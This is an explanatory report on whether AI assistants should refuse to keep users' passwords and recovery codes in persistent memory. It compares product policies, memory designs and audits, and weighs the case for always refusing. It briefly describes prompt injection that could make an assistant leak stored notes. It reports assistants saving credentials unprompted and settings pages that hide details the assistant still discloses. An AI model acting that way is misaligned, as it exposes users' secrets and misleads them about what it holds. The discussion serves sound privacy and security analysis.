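# Should AI assistants refuse to remember passwords and other credentials that users ask them to keep?

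## How assistant memory works and what counts as a credential

Persistent memory is storage that lets an AI assistant use information from earlier conversations in later ones. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have some version of it. A user who mentions a job, diet or project once does not have to explain it again. Some users also ask the assistant to keep a credential, which here means any information that gives access to an account, device or service.

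A user might tell an assistant, "Remember that my email recovery code is 7730 4821." A recovery code restores access to an account when the normal login fails, and it usually works only once. Whether the assistant should comply depends partly on where the message goes after the user sends it.

Memory products name their functions differently. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing memory systems, reduces these functions to four operations so that products can be compared. *Retain* takes in new information, which can involve extracting a fact, checking it against existing notes and storing it. *Recall* returns notes relevant to a query. *Delete* removes or invalidates a particular note. *Consolidate* merges duplicates, summarises and resolves contradictions in the stored notes.

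For the recovery code, retain would produce a note such as "User's email recovery code is 7730 4821". Recall would find the note months later, when the user says they have lost access to their email. Delete ought to remove it once the user has used the code. Consolidate might merge it with another note about the same account, putting the email address and the code on one line.

Deletion from an assistant's memory is unreliable. Goel and colleagues ran 100 scenarios in which a user told an agent some facts and later asked it to forget one, counting a success only if the agent had demonstrably known the fact beforehand. Three of the five memory systems erased nothing, while Letta succeeded in 19% of cases and the team's own prototype, MilaMem, in 47%. Some of these failures reflect how the team connected the systems. One of the three that erased nothing can delete a record by its identifier,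 but the test setup did not expose that function. Even when MilaMem succeeds, it only hides the note from search, and the text stays in a raw log. A user who stores a code now therefore cannot count on having the assistant forget it later.

### Two ways to write a note

In one design, the language model that talks to the user also requests the write. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a guide for developers building on Claude, sets out the sequence:

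1. The model reads the user's message and issues a structured request containing a command (`create`), a file path and the text to put in the file.
2. The developer's application carries out the request on storage that the developer controls, and returns a confirmation.
3. At the start of a later task, the model asks for a listing of the memory directory, then for any file that looks relevant.
4. The application sends back the file's contents as numbered lines of text.

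The recovery code would pass through all four steps as ordinary text. Between the first and second steps, the application can inspect the text and remove anything sensitive. Anthropic recommends this to developers who want more protection than the model's usual reluctance to save such information.

In the other design, the assistant answers as normal while a separate memory manager observes the conversation and picks out facts worth keeping. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) treats these as the two common designs and gives Mem0, a memory product, as an example of the external manager. ChatGPT has used both. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the original 2024 feature wrote notes during the conversation and relied on strong cues such as the word "remember". In 2025 OpenAI added a background process that builds memory from many past chats without an explicit request,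 and in 2026 it rebuilt the whole system around that process.

Developers choose between the designs mostly for speed and timing. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, notes that a write during the conversation takes effect at once and lets the application notify the user, but it slows the reply and requires the model to do two jobs. A background write adds no delay, but new information may not reach other conversations until the process next runs.

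The two designs also differ in whether the assistant's reply about a credential can be relied on. When the model writes its own notes, it produces both the reply and the notes, so "I won't save that" can be accurate. When a background manager writes them, the assistant could decline to keep a credential and the manager, a separate program, could still extract it from the same message a few minutes later. The assistant could also promise to remember a credential and a filter could then drop the note.

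To make a refusal effective, a developer therefore needs a retention policy, a rule about what may be stored, that covers every way information can enter memory. Goel and colleagues tested such a policy by having a language model check each incoming entry against a user's written instruction, such as a ban on keeping health information. Without the check, MilaMem could later recall up to 100% of the prohibited facts. With the check, it recalled at most 15.63% of them, but its recall of permitted facts fell from 100% to 84.47%. The policies also accept or reject whole entries, so if a message combined the recovery code with a harmless reminder, neither would be stored.

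### The transcript is a second copy

A saved memory is a note stored separately from the transcript of the chat it came from. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not automatically delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory leaves the original words in the chat. To remove the information, a user has to delete both, and OpenAI may still hold logs of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. Claude's memory entries also remain after the conversation that produced them is deleted, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

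When an assistant declines to save a recovery code, the code is still in the transcript, and the assistant may be able to retrieve it later. ChatGPT can draw on past chats if the user has that setting on, and Claude can search them on paid plans. A user whose request was refused in March could ask for the code in June and get it from the old conversation. Temporary or incognito chats avoid some of this, but the user has to open one before typing the code, and so before the assistant can refuse.

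Even if a credential remains in the chat transcript, refusing to save it to memory prevents a second, more convenient copy. A saved memory is a short statement kept for likely reuse, while a transcript is one long record among hundreds that a search has to find.

### What happens when a note comes back

Pulipaka and colleagues describe the whole cycle in two lines. Let *M* be the memory bank, *U* the user's input together with any attached material, *W* the mechanism that writes notes, *R* the mechanism that retrieves them and *G* the model that generates replies. After one session the memory bank becomes

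*M′* = *M* ∪ *W*(*U*, *M*)

and in a later session, with a new input *U′*, the reply *y* is

*y* = *G*(*U′*, *R*(*U′*, *M′*)).

The second line matters most for a credential because whatever *R* returns becomes part of the input to *G*, alongside the new message. A retention policy acts on *W*, but in a product that can search old chats, *R* can effectively also draw on the transcripts, so blocking the write does not by itself keep the code out of a later reply.

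Strands Agents' *Memory*, the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, describes two ways to retrieve notes: recall, where the agent searches its notes with a tool, and injection, where the software automatically adds relevant notes to the prompt before the model runs. With injection, if the user mentions email, the software might match that to the recovery code and add the code to the prompt, even though nobody asked for it.

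Anthropic encrypts Claude's memory entries at rest, which protects them on disk, but the model can only use a note as plain text in its context. Text in the context can end up in the output, whether the user asks for it or a hidden instruction in a web page does. A password manager stores credentials in encrypted form and can fill them in when needed without a language model reading them.

The word "remember" can refer to three different acts. An assistant *uses* a credential when, for example, the user pastes in a code and asks which of two accounts its format matches. It *saves* the credential when it writes it to persistent memory, and *repeats* it when it prints the value in a later conversation. A developer can set a separate rule for each act, such as allowing use within a conversation but forbidding saving, or allowing saving but restricting repetition.

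Goel and colleagues tried that last arrangement on personal details in general. They gave agents 729 tasks that involved writing a message to someone, with some notes in memory that were appropriate to share and others that were not. MilaMem revealed at least one inappropriate detail in 57.61% of tasks. When a second model screened each recalled note and passed on sensitive ones only if the task clearly needed them, that share fell to 31.82%, and the share of helpful answers fell from 74.90% to 70.10%. The notes stayed in the store throughout. This kind of screening cannot always withhold a recovery code, because the user saves the code so that the assistant can repeat it later.

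### Deliberate requests and incidental capture

The sentence about the recovery code is a deliberate request, an explicit instruction to remember a particular credential. In incidental capture, a user mentions a credential for some other purpose and the assistant saves it anyway. For example, a programmer pastes in a configuration file to find a bug, and the assistant saves an API key (a string that lets one program use another company's service) from the file to memory.

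Assistants save most notes of any kind without being told to. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries donated by 80 ChatGPT users, mainly in Europe and the United States. Only 84 entries, about 4%, followed an explicit request. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that more than 95% of entries arose without a direct command.

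Both teams identified requests by searching the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", and Zaman and Hoque also allowed for misspellings. These searches would probably have missed a request like "here's my code, I'll need it again in the spring". The true share of deliberate requests may therefore be somewhat higher than 4 or 5%, but the searches would have to have missed a great many requests for it to be much higher. Neither figure is specific to credentials, and people may well be more explicit about a recovery code than about their taste in restaurants, because they know they will need the exact characters.

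The distinction matters because the objection to incidental capture, that the user never asked for the note and may not know it exists, does not apply to a deliberate request. Hardly anyone disputes that objection, but any case for refusing a deliberate request has to rest on something else. Technical safeguards often ignore the difference. NVIDIA's *What prevents an AI coding agent from writing API keys* (2026) describes a scanner in its NemoClaw software that checks attempted writes to an agent's memory files for 14 patterns typical of secrets and blocks any matches. As described, the scanner checks only the text, not whether the user asked to save it, so it would block a deliberate request to save an API key as readily as an accidental write. It would be more likely to miss a bank PIN, which looks like any other four-digit number.

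### What is at stake with each kind of credential

Credentials differ in what the owner loses if they leak, what the owner loses by forgetting them, and whether the owner can change them afterwards.

| Credential | If someone else gets it | If the owner forgets it | Can the owner change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home Wi-Fi password | Use of the home network by people within range | Little; a connected device may show it, or the owner can reset the router | Yes, but every device then needs the new one |
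| Bank PIN | Cash and purchases, if the thief also has the card | A delay while the bank sorts it out | Yes |
| Email password | The mailbox, and other accounts through password resets | Little if recovery works; otherwise the mailbox | Yes |
| Email recovery code | Possible entry to the mailbox until the code is spent or replaced | Nothing until the normal login fails, then perhaps the account | Yes, while the owner can still log in |
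| API key | Whatever the key permits, often including charges to the owner | Little; the owner can issue another | Yes, but software using the old key stops working |
| Cryptocurrency seed phrase | All the funds in the wallet | All the funds, if no working device still holds the wallet | No; the owner must move the funds to a new wallet |

The email password ranks high because, as the NI Cyber Security Centre's *Use a strong and separate password for your email* warns, someone who gets into a mailbox can reset the passwords of the owner's other accounts.

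A seed phrase, the extreme case on every count, is a series of words from which the software derives the keys to all the accounts in a wallet. In MetaMask, a popular wallet, the phrase has twelve words. MetaMask's *User Guide* explains that anyone holding the phrase has complete access and that the company keeps no copy, and it advises owners to write the phrase down by hand. If the phrase leaks, the owner cannot reset it for the existing address. Slush's *What if I suspect someone has my seed phrase?*, a help page from another wallet provider, tells users to create a new wallet and move everything to it immediately.

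Recovery codes are harder to classify. NIST, the US standards agency, writes in its digital identity guidelines that saved recovery codes should be kept offline, for instance on paper, and that a service must invalidate a code after use and issue a new one. The owner can also ask for a replacement at any time. Google's *Sign in with backup codes* explains that each backup code works once and that creating a new set cancels the old one. An owner who notices a leak in time can therefore replace the code. An owner who forgets the code may not notice any harm for years, but may then lose the account. IDPro, an association for people who work on digital identity, gives the example of a Reddit user who has lost the password, the second login device and the backup codes, and has no way left to recover the account.

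That combination explains why someone would want an assistant to hold the code. But if the user signs in to the assistant through the same email account, they may not be able to reach the note when they need it.

A single rule for all credentials has to cover both a Wi-Fi password that the owner already reads out to guests and a recovery phrase that someone could use to empty a cryptocurrency wallet in minutes. There are three main positions on what the rule should be. The first, *always refuse*, is that an assistant should never save a credential to memory, whatever the user says. The second, *honour the request*, is that it should save a credential when an informed user explicitly asks. The third, *redirect*, is that it should decline to store the credential but meet the need another way, for example by helping the user put it in a password manager and remembering only where it is.

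## What memory products say about credentials and what they have stored

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all publish help pages about what their assistants remember, but none of the current pages states whether the assistant will save a password if the user asks. The pages do set rules for subjects such as health, religion and government ID numbers. A user who wants to know how an assistant will handle a recovery code has to infer it from those rules or test it.

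The omission is a little surprising, because a rule against storing credentials can be very short. The one in LangChain's *MEMORY_SYSTEM_PROMPT*, a set of instructions for agents with memory, is a single sentence.

### ChatGPT

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's memory on 13 February 2024, it wrote in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) that it was steering ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information, such as details about a user's health, "unless you explicitly ask it to". Joanne Jang, a product lead at OpenAI, went further the same day. Metz's *ChatGPT is going to start remembering personal details about you now* (2024) reports her saying that ChatGPT already steered users away from offering passwords or passport numbers, and that OpenAI had designed the memory feature to refuse to save them.

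Both statements can be true, because OpenAI may have let ChatGPT save health details on request but not passwords. The announcement covers only health details and similar information, though, so someone who had read nothing else would expect ChatGPT to save a password on request.

In August 2025, people outside OpenAI published *GPT-5 System Prompt*, which they presented as instructions extracted from ChatGPT. OpenAI did not release the text, so it may contain errors. The section on the `bio` tool, which ChatGPT used to write notes, lists sensitive categories that ChatGPT should not store unless the user clearly asks, including health, religion, political views, criminal record and precise location. Credentials are not on the list. The nearest entry covers machine-generated IDs and hashes (strings of characters that a program computes from other data) that could indirectly identify a user.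 Under an exception to all of the section's limits, ChatGPT should always call the tool if the user explicitly asks it to save something.

If the text is genuine, ChatGPT's 2025 written instructions in effect required it to honour the user's request, with no exception for passwords. ChatGPT may still have refused to store passwords, because OpenAI could have trained the model to decline them or put a filter behind the tool. Either would have produced the refusal that Jang described.

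OpenAI's public wording has since become looser. Dash and colleagues recorded that in January 2026 the company's memory FAQ still said OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to proactively remember sensitive information unless the user asked. The October 2026 help page omits this statement and does not explain what ChatGPT will do with a password. It says only that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it, and advises users to review their memory settings and to choose a temporary chat without personalisation when they want nothing remembered.

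To remove a credential from ChatGPT, a user has to check the saved memory, the original chat, the memory summary, archived chats, files in ChatGPT's Library and connected apps such as Gmail. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the information up but doesn't delete the source. OpenAI warns that the memory summary can omit details, so a credential missing from the summary may still be stored elsewhere.

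### Claude

Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes the three levels that Claude's memory has had since August 2026. Claude automatically saves everyday context, such as a user's job and projects. It saves sensitive topics, such as health, race, religion and politics, only if the user has opted in. It never saves certain other items, whatever the settings.

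A user can opt in to saving sensitive topics through the settings or from a notice that Claude shows the first time it declines to save one. Claude saves such topics from then on, but does not go back to earlier chats. Each time it saves one, a notice appears above the message box so that the user can review it. Older versions of the mobile app cannot show this notice, and Anthropic says Claude does not save sensitive items on those versions. If the user later turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it has saved.

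Anthropic's help page lists four kinds of information that Claude never saves "even if you ask": government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers and immigration status. Passwords are not on the list, which was the same in the August and November 2026 versions of the page. Anthropic's August announcement has a slightly different list, which omits both passwords and financial account numbers and adds anything that violates the company's usage policy.

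Anthropic introduces both lists with the word "includes", so they may be only examples, and the status of a password is unclear. Claude will save a password on request if it counts as everyday context, only for users who have opted in if it counts as a sensitive topic, and for no one if it belongs with the ID numbers. Read literally, the list requires Claude to refuse to save a bank account number, which people routinely print on invoices, but no published rule prevents it from saving the PIN for the bank card.

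Other Anthropic pages suggest that the company would prefer users not to share passwords. *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* lists passwords and private login credentials among the details that users should be thoughtful about sharing. This advice is about typing a password into a chat and does not cover what Claude will do if the user then asks it to remember the password. In its developer documentation, Anthropic mentions that Claude is usually reluctant to save sensitive information but does not define "sensitive", so the documentation does not settle the question either.

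Anthropic promises that Claude will tell the user when it cannot save something on the never-saved list. This matters for a recovery code because a user who wrongly believes that Claude has kept it may not write it down elsewhere, and may discover the mistake only when locked out of the account.

By November 2026 users could also turn memory off for a single chat. Claude then saves nothing from that chat to memory, but it can still find the chat later when it searches past conversations. Someone who wants to keep a password out of both memory and search has to use an incognito chat.

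### Gemini and the two Copilots

Gemini users can save information in the settings or by asking during a chat. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives one reason why Gemini might not save something: Google's systems have detected a possible violation of its terms of service. A user who asks Gemini to keep their own recovery code is not obviously violating anything, so on this wording Gemini would save it. Gemini's published rules are therefore the closest of any major assistant's to *honour the request*, although Google may not have had credentials in mind.

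Google is more cautious about what users type. In its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, which has accompanying questions and answers from October 2026, Google asks users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a human reviewer to see. The notice also includes the instruction "Don't enter login or payment information into Gemini chats." But this instruction is in the section on screen automation, a feature that lets Gemini operate apps on an Android phone, where someone who only wants to know about memory is unlikely to look.

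Human review also limits what a user can delete. Google disconnects some chats from the user's account, sends them to reviewers, and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes them from the account. A reviewer who saw only a recovery code would not know whose it was, unless the user had also typed their email address.

Gemini routinely stores one kind of credential, the cookies that prove to a website that a user has logged in. They are kept in a remote browser that Gemini can use to carry out tasks on the web. Google retains them to make later tasks easier, and deleting them signs the user out of every site in that browser. This storage is separate from Gemini's memory and works without the user typing a password into the chat.

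Microsoft's consumer Copilot has the firmest general wording. Microsoft states in its privacy FAQ that Copilot "does not remember demographic or other sensitive data", and mentions no exception for data that users ask Copilot to remember. It doesn't specify whether "other sensitive data" includes passwords. Most people would probably assume it does, but Microsoft's examples of sensitive topics (age, gender, race, health and political affiliation) are all personal characteristics, and a filter built around them might not recognise an API key.

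Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for workplaces, has separate rules. Microsoft says the product stores memories in a hidden folder in the user's work mailbox, and that administrators cannot restrict what types of information it saves. They can search and export saved memories with the tools they use for other mailbox data. An employer's automatic deletion rules do not apply to memories. If a company deletes Copilot chats after three months, a memory saved from one of them stays until someone deletes it.

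> **Example: a recovery code in a work assistant**
>
> An employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to remember the recovery code for a personal email account, and Copilot saves it. Three months later, the company deletes the chat under its normal policy, and the employee assumes the code is gone too. A year after that, an administrator searching the employee's mailbox data for an unrelated investigation finds the code among the saved memories.

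In a post on its community site, Microsoft says that a "Memory updated" signal appears under a reply when Copilot has saved something, and suggests using temporary chats for highly sensitive information.

### Firefox

Smart Window, the part of the Firefox browser with a built-in assistant, is useful for comparison because its memory instructions are public. In the source code as of January 2026, Mozilla has a language model build memories in three steps:

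1. The model reads the user's browsing, search and chat history and writes short statements of four to ten words about the user's interests and behaviour, such as comparing white jeans under $80.
2. The model merges statements that express the same idea.
3. The model removes any statement that contains sensitive information.

The instructions for the third step list health, finance, legal matters, politics, demographics and identifying details such as addresses, phone numbers, emails and IDs as sensitive. They do not mention passwords, keys or other credentials. The list is open-ended ("includes, but is not limited to"), so the model would probably remove a password it came across, but Mozilla has left that to the model's judgement.

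The first step may well offer more protection than the filter, because it is meant to identify interests and behaviour, and a password is neither. Firefox also differs from the other products in where it keeps the results. According to Mozilla's *Memories in Smart Window*, a Mozilla server processes the history but retains none of it, and the memories are stored on the user's device.

The table compares the published rules. "Not stated" means that the company's memory pages give no answer.

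| Product and date of the rules | Explicit rule on credentials | Effect of an explicit request | Notice to the user | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, October 2026 | None | ChatGPT saves details on request; no stated exception for credentials | "Sources" may appear under a reply that uses a memory | User deletes the memory, the chat and any other copies; OpenAI may keep logs for up to 30 days |
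| Claude, November 2026 | None; passwords are not on the never-saved list | Claude saves on request, except for items on that list | On saving a sensitive topic, and on refusing a listed item | User deletes a single topic or resets all memory; deleting the chat is not enough |
| Gemini, August and October 2026 | None for memory; advice against typing logins, under screen automation | Gemini saves unless Google detects a possible breach of its terms | Usually a label under a reply that uses saved information | Saved information stays until the user deletes it |
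| Copilot (consumer), August 2026 | None; a general rule against remembering "sensitive data" | Not stated | In the first few conversations and periodically, that personalisation is on | User deletes memories or turns personalisation off; past chats remain |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, May 2026 | None, and administrators cannot add one | Copilot saves on request; no stated exception for credentials | "Memory updated" under the reply | User deletes the memory; administrators can also delete it |
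| Firefox Smart Window, January 2026 | None; the filter's list does not name credentials | Not stated | The assistant tags the memories it used in a reply | Memories are on the user's device |

### What two audits found in ChatGPT's memory

A published rule, or the lack of one, is only a rough guide to what a product stores. Two audits, one by Dash and colleagues and the other by the researcher Kiran Garimella, used data donated by users to examine notes that ChatGPT had written. They cover saved memories, but not what ChatGPT draws from past chats through the background process that OpenAI now relies on.

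The users in the study by Dash and colleagues had obtained their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The team searched the records for the `bio` tool's confirmations of memory updates, then traced each one to the user message that triggered it. Of 22,971 user messages, 2,050 led to a memory entry.

The team's word search counted 84 entries, about 4%, as requested, and these came from 25 people. One of the trigger words was "forget", so some of the 84 were presumably instructions to remove a memory rather than save one.

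The study does not report how many entries contained credentials. It classified entries by the GDPR's definitions and found that 28% contained personal data and 7% contained the specially protected kind, such as health or religion. The 7% figure bears on OpenAI's rule against saving sensitive information unprompted. Seven per cent of 2,050 is about 143 entries. Even if all 84 detected requests had concerned specially protected data, about 60 of those entries would have had no detected request. The margin is not large, given that the trigger words will have missed some requests and that the model that labelled the entries agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a stated rule against saving a category of data keeps it out of memory.

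Dash and colleagues also checked how closely the notes followed what users had written. On average, 84% of the words in a note had appeared in the user's earlier chats or notes. A language model acting as judge rated 77% of the notes as directly stated or paraphrased, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. Paraphrasing is fine for recording a taste in music, but a recovery code is useless if even one digit is wrong. These averages come almost entirely from ordinary prose, so they do not measure how reliably ChatGPT copies a string of digits.

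The larger audit, Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, analysed 12,112 memories from 766 users in countries including India, Brazil and Pakistan. It used GPT-5 to label each memory for several kinds of sensitive content, including passwords. Garimella notes that earlier public descriptions of ChatGPT's memory feature had ruled out intentionally keeping passwords, government ID numbers and medical records.

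GPT-5 placed six memories in the password category. Most only described how a user's login system worked and contained no secret. Two reproduced a credential word for word:

- A student had been doing database homework, and ChatGPT saved both the username and the password for MySQL, a widely used database program.
- Another memory contained a project token for Mixpanel, a service that analyses how people use a website or app. According to Garimella, the token would give anyone access to the account's analytics.

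Two in 12,112 is about one memory in 6,000. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass that took a few hours, and warns that the results may not be fully correct. The real number could be somewhat higher, because a labelling model can recognise a password when the note calls it one, but might mistake "User's code is 7730 4821" for a door number or a discount code.

The audits differ sharply on how often users asked ChatGPT to save a memory. Garimella found signs of an explicit request in only 0.6% of entries (about 73), while Dash and colleagues measured a rate of 4%, which would have been nearly 500 of Garimella's entries. The audits studied different populations and may have used different methods. Dash and colleagues searched users' messages, but Garimella does not explain how the analysis detected a request. If GPT-5 judged from the text of the memory alone, it would have missed most requests,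 because "User prefers short answers" reads the same whether or not the user asked ChatGPT to save it. For that reason, the 4% figure is the better guide, despite the smaller sample.

### Why the audits say little about deliberate requests

ChatGPT saved both of the verbatim credentials without being asked, after the student and the Mixpanel user typed them to get help with a problem. So its safeguards against saving credentials sometimes failed, but these cases do not show what it does when someone asks it to keep a password.

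Garimella reports no credential that a user had asked ChatGPT to save. One possible explanation is that users hardly ever ask. Another is that they ask fairly often and ChatGPT refuses, as Jang said it would. An audit of saved entries cannot distinguish between these, because it counts only the requests that succeeded. The donated data also includes the conversations, so a researcher could search them for requests to remember a credential and check how many led to an entry, but neither audit did this.

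*FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and the companion chatbot Replika, comes closer, because it tested the effect of telling an assistant to store personal details about a user, such as family circumstances, health and finances. The effect varied widely by product. Compared with a baseline without the instruction, the share of these details that the assistant later disclosed in answer to a general question rose by 28.9 percentage points for Claude, 27.7 for Copilot, 13.3 for Gemini and 2.4 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's small increase may partly reflect how much it kept without being told to. In the baseline, it disclosed 31.3% of the details when asked about the user, compared with 6.0% for Claude.

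The same audit found that the settings pages where users are supposed to check and delete their memories can omit details that an assistant will still disclose. In the baseline, Gemini and Copilot displayed none of the details as stored memories but disclosed 16.9% and 18.1% of them, respectively, when asked. A user who had told either assistant a recovery code might see nothing in the settings and wrongly conclude that the assistant no longer had it.

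Highly sensitive identifiers, such as passport and US Social Security numbers, did not appear in the visible memory of any of the five products. This fits Anthropic's list of items that Claude never saves and Jang's statement about ChatGPT. But this result, too, comes from the baseline, in which nobody had told the assistants to store anything.

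## The case for always refusing

LangChain's memory prompt contains the clearest published statement of *always refuse*. One sentence in the prompt bans the agent from storing passwords, API keys, access tokens or any other credentials in memory, files or the system prompt. The prompt is the default in Deep Agents, LangChain's software for building agents. Under a further instruction, if a user provides an API key or asks where to put one, the agent must not save the key or repeat it in a reply.

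Most of LangChain's prompt encourages the agent to save information. The agent is supposed to save useful information promptly, even if nobody asks, and an explicit request to remember something comes first on the list of occasions for saving. In one worked example, the agent asks for the email address of the user's Google account and writes it to memory. The same agent would have to refuse to save the password for that account. The ban is therefore an exception, for credentials only, to a general rule of doing what the user asks.

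LangChain doesn't give a reason for the exception. Nor does it suggest what the agent should tell the user, or where the key ought to go instead. But people who build and criticise password storage have argued about similar questions for years, and a case for the ban can draw on four claims:

1. Assistant memory is not built to protect secrets.
2. Users cannot easily judge how well it protects them.
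3. An assistant that accepts a secret implies that the secret is safe there.
4. A fixed rule is more predictable than case-by-case judgement, and it is harder to talk a model out of.

### Memory is not a vault

Setu Loomba and Brenda Leong, of the law firm ZwillGen, describe saved memory as identifiable, queryable storage that may look like a conventional database of personal information. They add that attackers have an incentive to manipulate saved notes because the notes influence later behaviour (*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, 2026). LangChain warns its agent that text in memory may be outdated, incorrect or written by someone other than the current user. People may tolerate that in a note about coding style, but few would accept it where they keep passwords.

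Google's Chrome browser has a built-in password manager that encrypts what it stores on most systems, but it always refuses to save the user's Google password. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ*, from the open-source project behind the browser, explains that this password by default protects all the others that Chrome copies between devices. If Chrome saved it with them, a thief who got into the saved passwords once could use it to come back later for any the user had added since.

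The same reasoning applies to someone who signs in to an assistant through an email account and asks the assistant to remember the email password. An intruder who got into the assistant for five minutes could take the password, gain lasting access to the mailbox, and use the mailbox to get back into the assistant.

Chrome's refusal is narrow, though. The browser will save the passwords of the user's other Google accounts, because they don't protect the rest of the collection. The safe-and-combination argument supports refusing to store a few particular credentials, but not a home Wi-Fi password.

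Assistants' memory is not currently built to store secrets securely, but a provider could add encrypted storage that the language model never reads. People who favor always refusing could accept this with little change to their position, because the provider would then have built a password manager, and the credential would no longer be in the assistant's memory. A harder objection for them is that even a poor place to keep a credential may be better than wherever the user would otherwise put it. Judging whether it is better requires evidence about what people do after a refusal.

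### Users cannot easily judge the protection

To judge how safe a note is, a user would have to find out who can read it, how many copies exist and what deletion removes. The settings pages are unreliable guides because some omit details that the assistant will still disclose. On this view, the assistant can't infer from an explicit request to save a password that the user understands the risk.

Hardly anyone can judge the encryption in a password manager either. People rely on the maker's reputation and on advice from others, and an assistant could give similar advice before saving anything. If the problem is that users lack information, giving it to them is a more direct remedy than refusing.

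The claim is also untrue of some users, including many of LangChain's. A programmer who runs Deep Agents on a personal laptop may know exactly which file holds the agent's memory and who can open it. The ban covers that programmer too. One argument for this is that the agent cannot reliably tell the programmer from a customer who is using the finished product and has never seen the file.

### The false sense of security: Chrome's master password

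The idea that accepting a secret implies it is safe came up publicly in August 2013. Elliott Kember, a software developer, was importing his browser bookmarks from Safari into Chrome when he found that Chrome required him to import his saved passwords too. A settings page would then display any of them in plain text when he clicked "show".

Kember's *Chrome's insane password security strategy* (2013) complained that Chrome had no master password (a single password that unlocks the others) and did not warn users that saved passwords were visible. He accepted the usual technical reply that a computer is already insecure once someone else has physical access to it. But he objected that Google advertised Chrome to the general public, most of whom did not know how it worked, without explaining this clearly.

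Justin Schuh, the head of Chrome security, replied on the forum Hacker News that the only strong boundary around stored passwords was the user's operating system account, and that barriers inside that account were "mostly just theater" (quoted in Pixel Envy's blog post *Chrome's Insane Password Security Strategy*). Chromium still justifies this view on the grounds that someone logged in as the user can read every file the user can read, change the programs on the machine and send the data elsewhere. A master password would stop that person from clicking "show" but not from getting the passwords some other way.

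Schuh also claimed that a master password would make people less safe by giving them "a false sense of security and encouraging dangerous behavior". He presumably meant things like lending out an unlocked laptop. He wrote that Google had spent years evaluating the question and had "quite a bit of data", but he included no figures in the comment.

The critics mostly worried about people the user knows, rather than hackers. Tim Berners-Lee, in *Re: Tweet about Passwords* (2013), an email to a colleague, wrote that the threat came from colleagues and family members, not "hardened black hats". He had earlier summed up the problem on Twitter as how to get your big sister's passwords. The security writer Graham Cluley gave the example of a guest who borrows a laptop to check email. In *Google Chrome to finally protect your passwords a little better*, he agreed that a master password would not keep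 out hackers, but thought it would stop most people likely to snoop.

Schwartz (2013), in *Chrome Security Shocker Creates Password Anxiety*, reported that other browsers already handled saved passwords differently from Chrome. Safari asked for the user's main keychain password before showing them, and Firefox and Opera offered an optional master password. A 2010 article comparing Chrome with Firefox in LWN, a Linux news site, had anticipated the critics' best reply to Schuh. It argued that the average user may well overestimate a master password, but that this doesn't mean it provides no protection.

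Google then partly addressed the criticism. Pixel Envy's *Chrome’s Insane Password Security Strategy, Redux* describes an experimental setting in a later version of Chromium that asked Mac users for their system password before revealing a saved one. Chrome now asks for a password at that point on some platforms. The Chromium project says the prompt is meant to stop people displaying their passwords by accident, for example while sharing a screen, and is "not considered a robust defense".

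In May 2025 a user proposed that Chrome require a separate PIN before filling in a password, so that a friend borrowing the laptop could not log in to the owner's accounts (Dinh, 2025, *There is one thing called $0.value vulnerability*). A Chromium developer replied that the team did not consider this kind of thing a vulnerability.

A larger change came in July 2024, when Google (2024) announced app-bound encryption for Chrome on Windows. Until then, any program running under the user's account could have Chrome's stored data decrypted, and password-stealing malware took advantage of this. The new system works in three steps:

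1. When Chrome encrypts a secret, a service with system-level privileges writes the identity of the requesting program into the encrypted data.
2. When a program asks to decrypt the data, the service checks that program's identity.
3. If another program is asking, decryption fails.

Google applied this to cookies first and planned to extend it to passwords. It acknowledged that malware could still get round the protection by gaining system privileges or injecting code into Chrome, but argued that either would take attackers more effort and make antivirus software more likely to notice them. This is a barrier between programs that belong to the same user, which is roughly what Schuh had called theatre. Google defends it much as LWN and Cluley defended the master password, on the grounds that imperfect protection can be worth having if it stops some attackers.

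The dispute gives *always refuse* less support than the phrase "false sense of security" suggests. Schuh was arguing against adding a weak lock, and Chrome went on saving passwords throughout. Nobody quoted in the dispute proposed that it stop, although Cluley advised people to use a dedicated password manager instead. Chrome's password manager even ignores websites' instructions not to remember what is typed in a password field. Chromium's reasons are that saving passwords lets people use unique and more complex ones, and that the instruction took control from the user and gave it to the site's developer.

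Still, the worry has more force for an assistant than for a browser, because an assistant that says "I'll remember that" is explicitly reassuring the user, even though it may be keeping the password as an ordinary note. The assistant could correct any false impression by warning the user before it saves the password. A supporter of *always refuse* can answer that the note may last for years after the user's only warning.

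But refusing can also give false reassurance. A user who is told "I won't save that" may forget that the transcript still contains the credential, unless the assistant mentions it.

### A fixed rule is harder to argue with

Under a complete ban, the model has to decide only whether a text is a credential before saving it. If the assistant may save credentials when an informed user asks, the model also has to decide whether the user understands the risk and whether the instruction came from the user. It could instead have come from a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in content the assistant reads and meant to make it act against its user.

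A ban also makes most arguments for an exception irrelevant. A user might insist that the account is only for testing, that they work in security, or that they are about to board a plane and have no pen. A conditional rule requires the assistant to weigh each claim, usually with no way to check it, while under a ban the answer is the same even if every claim is true. People can also learn a fixed rule once and plan around it, without being surprised that the assistant kept one code and refused another.

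Browsers have a few fixed refusals of this kind. Chrome lets users click past some warnings about an insecure connection but not others. It removes the option only when the real website has previously asked for this stricter treatment and Chrome can be fairly certain that the server it has reached is not the real one. The strictness is justified in those cases because an attack, or a fault that looks just like one, is likely.

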